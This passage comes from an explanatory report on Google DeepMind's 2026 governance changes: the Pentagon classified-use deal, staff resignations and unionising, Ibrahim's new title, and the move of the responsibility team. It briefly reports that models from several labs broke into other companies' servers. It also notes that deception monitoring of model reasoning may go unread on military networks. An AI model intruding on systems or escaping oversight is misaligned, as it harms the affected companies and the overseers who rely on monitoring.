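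Google's new principles kept the old test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, but no longer ruled out any application in advance. Google would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on general-purpose technology that was already widely available. Ibrahim's answer relied on the same distinction between what the lab builds for a purpose and what a customer does with a standard product.

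Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Google had kept its method of weighing benefits and risks but deleted two explicit prohibitions, and Hassabis had co-written the announcement. Ibrahim does not seem to have said publicly whether her promise to staff still stood.

### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing contract with the US Defense Department to let the military use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Pentagon can use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Ibrahim had left the COO post three months earlier, and no public evidence connects her to the agreement.

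Google stated in the contract that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording did not bind the Pentagon. Google also has no right to veto lawful military decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, said Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do. He thought OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave firmer guarantees on surveillance, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it.

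A Google spokesperson defended the agreement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), saying the company was proud to support national security alongside other leading companies in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and the defence of critical infrastructure. Google considered providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms a responsible way to give that support. The spokesperson did not mention the risk of refusing. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to stop using its products, a decision Anthropic challenged in court.

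In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, TNW reported. So the company seems willing to sell general access to its models but not to build a particular weapon.

More than 600 employees had asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the agreement. They argued that refusing all classified work was the only way to be sure Google's AI did not contribute to autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because such uses could occur on classified systems without the company knowing. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini were still too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because Google would find it hard to tighten the terms once its models were more capable.

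Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the agreement and left on 9 June 2026. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a 25-page alternative he wrote, with contract terms and an internal body to review military deals. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to more junior colleagues, and he never received an assessment. He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that Musk's company xAI would have supplied its models anyway. He still thinks a refusal from Google, after Anthropic's, might have encouraged other companies to resist.

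Turner's best argument is that Google says it weighs benefits against harms, but it cannot weigh the harms of uses it is not allowed to know about. He also connects the agreement with the risk of losing control of AI, which Ibrahim had put at the far end of her continuum. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but Turner expects that nobody with the right training will read that reasoning on an isolated military network.

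René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned over the agreement and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Turner knew of no other resignations over it when he wrote, but by August Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that "multiple employees" had publicly given the agreement as their reason for leaving. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left that month to start a company. Turner had asked Dean to use his influence against the agreement and wanted him to threaten to quit, but nothing public links Dean's departure to the Pentagon.

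The agreement does not clearly break the first part of what Ibrahim told staff in 2024, because Gemini is a general-purpose model and there is no public evidence that Google DeepMind has designed an application for weapons or mass surveillance. Critics would reply that giving a military access to Gemini with so few limits on its use amounts to deploying it for whatever the military chooses. Turner argues in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that the agreement appears to violate a pledge DeepMind signed in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons in any way. That pledge was broader than Ibrahim's promise and is harder to reconcile with the contract.

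The second part has held up worse. Ibrahim had cited Google's terms of use as a safeguard, but for this customer they appear to permit any lawful use. The full contract is not public, so some of the acceptable use policy may still apply, but Google would have little way to enforce it on a classified network.

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at Google DeepMind in London voted by 98% to seek recognition for their union and a second one, Unite, which would represent about 1,000 people. The wider staff had not voted. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the members' demands the return of the written pledge against weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics body, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the request was at a very early stage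 and that the company valued "constructive dialogue with employees".

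## The 2026 changes: Ibrahim's new title and the responsibility team's move

Ibrahim had already left the COO post when the Pentagon agreement divided the lab's staff. Over the following months, Google moved more of the lab's management into the wider company. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in early August. By the end of the month, Google had told the responsibility team that the team would move from the lab to global affairs, the central division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's roughly 90 members test models for severe risks and study how the models affect users.

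### The chief AI readiness officer

Ibrahim took her new title in January 2026, apparently without a public announcement from Google. Royle, who interviewed her in August, called it a promotion. She was the first person to hold the post, as she had been with the one she took in 2018, so there is no predecessor's record to show what the job involves.

According to *Chief AI Readiness Officer, Google DeepMind*, published by Team4Tech, the charity Ibrahim co-founded, her remit includes "helping prepare the world for more powerful & capable AI", and she leads teams that work with industry, education, government and civil society. AI Magazine's *Top100 Women 2026* (2026) also lists preparing institutions and societies for AI, but adds duties closer to her old job, such as helping to turn the lab's research into products while maintaining governance, ethics and "operational readiness". Team4Tech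 does not mention these duties, and it is the better source because Ibrahim probably wrote or approved its text and Royle describes the job in the same way.

Google has not published a list of the teams she leads. Stackforce, a website that compiles career profiles, lists four: frontier AI global affairs, public engagement, an impact accelerator and the responsibility team. Its wording about her role is almost identical to Team4Tech's, so both probably draw on something Ibrahim wrote. But the site also wrongly gives her title as CEO. If the list is right, Ibrahim stopped running the lab's operations but kept the people who tested its models, along with a policy team that was presumably separate from Google's central division.

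Google does not seem to have named another COO for DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff about the lab's new leadership, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) mention neither Ibrahim nor a COO. A lab with thousands of employees still needs someone to handle its budgets and hiring. One of her former deputies may do this under another title, or Google's central departments may have taken over the work.

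### Hassabis gives up the chief executive's post

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He told staff he felt AGI was close and wanted time to "focus on the big picture". He also planned to spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which he still leads. Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini model development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers.

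Nolan pointed out that Kavukcuoglu did not take the title of chief executive. He also remained Google's chief AI architect, a job Pichai had given him in 2025 to build Gemini into the company's products, and for which he had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions for the lab (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). He would therefore settle disputes between safety staff and product teams while also being responsible for getting the models into products.

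Reuters reported in 2025 that Hassabis had worked against some efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue, although his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business.

Much of the shift in power came before the announcement. Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year, and Hassabis had reduced his role in managing Gemini soon after starting it in 2023. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites an engineer who said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to Mountain View.

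Competition seems to have been the main reason for the overhaul. Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it trailed rivals in areas such as coding. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had told hundreds of the lab's staff in April to move faster, and Pichai wrote in his August message that "we have to accelerate all this work".

The day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a lab-wide meeting that daily work would stay the same and that several nontechnical teams would move into corporate Google. Cai does not name these teams, but they may have included legal, communications and government relations, which Ibrahim had overseen as COO. If those departments left, a new COO would have less to run, which may be why Google has not appointed one.

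Axios reported that some employees saw the August changes as a further loss of independence for the lab. They had a good case, because the lab started the year with its own chief executive and COO and apparently had neither by the end of August.

### The decision to move the responsibility team

The Wall Street Journal reported in late August that the responsibility team would join global affairs in early September. Its reporter, Erin Woo, had reviewed the internal email announcing the change, according to *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026). The newspaper had also seen discussions on an internal message board.

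The team studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. It also tests whether Google's models could help someone cause harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. These tests help show whether a model has crossed an alert threshold under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google has not said whether the same people run the assurance evaluations that go to the Responsibility and Safety Council.

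Testing a model's knowledge of nerve agents is technical work. Either Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu used the word "nontechnical" loosely on 6 August, or Google decided on this transfer separately.

Members of the team told managers they feared that the move would compromise the independence of their research and limit their view of what Gemini's developers were doing. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, an account by the free-expression nonprofit Blueprint for Free Speech, reports their concern that without that view, they might not know which research questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused.

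They also worried that they might miss cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). In July, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other companies' servers.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on safety and responsibility, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. In its published statement, Google did not address access to Gemini's developers, the more specific of the two complaints, or the refused transfers.

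The move may have been narrower than some headlines suggested. According to an anonymous Daily News summary, *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, the team keeps its access to the lab's computing resources, and other safety teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security stay where they are. Both details are plausible, but neither has a named source.

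### Google's earlier reorganisations

In April 2024 Google had argued for nearly the opposite arrangement. It moved the Responsible AI teams from its research division into Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to *Building for our AI future*. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing.

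Some of the people who joined the lab in 2024 may be among the 90 whom Google decided to move out in 2026. Either way, the 2024 reasoning applies to the team, because Google DeepMind still builds the models. Google does not seem to have explained why being near the models matters less now.

Global affairs had taken in a similar team in 2022, when Google moved the staff who checked projects against its AI Principles into the division. Google said it wanted more centralised governance, but some members of the team feared the move would bias their work. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a news article from January 2024, reported that the team had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

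Staff in 2026 had some reason to be sceptical when Google again promised that a move would strengthen their work. But one case is not enough to show that global affairs weakens the teams it receives, and the company reorganises often.

### Where such a team should sit

A good argument for taking safety testers out of an AI lab is that people who look for faults in a product should not work for the executive who needs to release it, particularly when that executive is trying to catch up with rivals. Google did not make this argument, but it already accepts a version of the principle, since it hides the questions in its assurance evaluations from the developers.

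Global affairs has its own conflict of interest, however. It represents Google to governments, which might justify new rules with evidence that a Google model could help someone make a biological weapon. An executive in charge of both lobbying and testing therefore has a reason to prefer mild findings or to keep bad ones private. The risk would be smaller if the team sat with compliance staff. In early 2024 the division included an office of compliance and integrity, which housed the AI Principles reviewers. Google has not said where in global affairs it planned to put the responsibility team.

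This conflict existed before 2026. When Ibrahim was COO, the lab's own safety staff already shared an executive with the people who dealt with governments, which weakens the complaint about independence. But Ibrahim worked inside the lab and co-chaired the council that reviewed its projects. Once the team is in another division, a dispute with Gemini's developers may have to go up to Pichai to reach someone with authority over both sides.

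The complaint about access is stronger. Testers can learn a good deal from a finished model, but they also need to know what abilities the developers plan to add and what has already gone wrong in training. Google's early assessments of new capabilities depend on this information. A team in global affairs could still do these assessments, but only if the lab shared its plans and unfinished models. The team's research on chatbot users would also depend on the lab's cooperation, since Kavukcuoglu now runs the Gemini app.

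Distance matters less for standardised tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined Gemini 3 before its release. But outside testers like the institute work best as a check on a company's own staff, and they can't easily replace people who see a model develop from month to month.

The transfer alone would leave release approval with the lab's Launch Review forum, but some of the people who gather evidence for those decisions would work elsewhere. This could work well if the forum had to wait for the team's results and answer the team's objections in writing. Google has not published a rule requiring either.

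On the public evidence, the staff had the stronger argument, because the plan would move the team further from the models without making it independent of Google's commercial and political interests. A central testing group outside both the lab and global affairs, with guaranteed early access to models, would address most of both sides' objections.

### What has happened since September

No public report seems to confirm that the team moved in early September as planned, or that Google dropped the plan. It is also unclear whether Ibrahim moved. In late November 2026 Team4Tech still listed her as Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, which suggests she stayed, though the charity may not have updated its page. If she stayed and the team left, she has probably lost direct control of the lab's main group for testing weapons risks, and her remaining work is mostly with people outside the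 company.

It is also unclear who chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. In March 2026 Google DeepMind's website still listed Ibrahim as co-chair, but it also still listed her as COO, so the page may have been out of date about the council too. Google does not appear to have named a new co-chair since.
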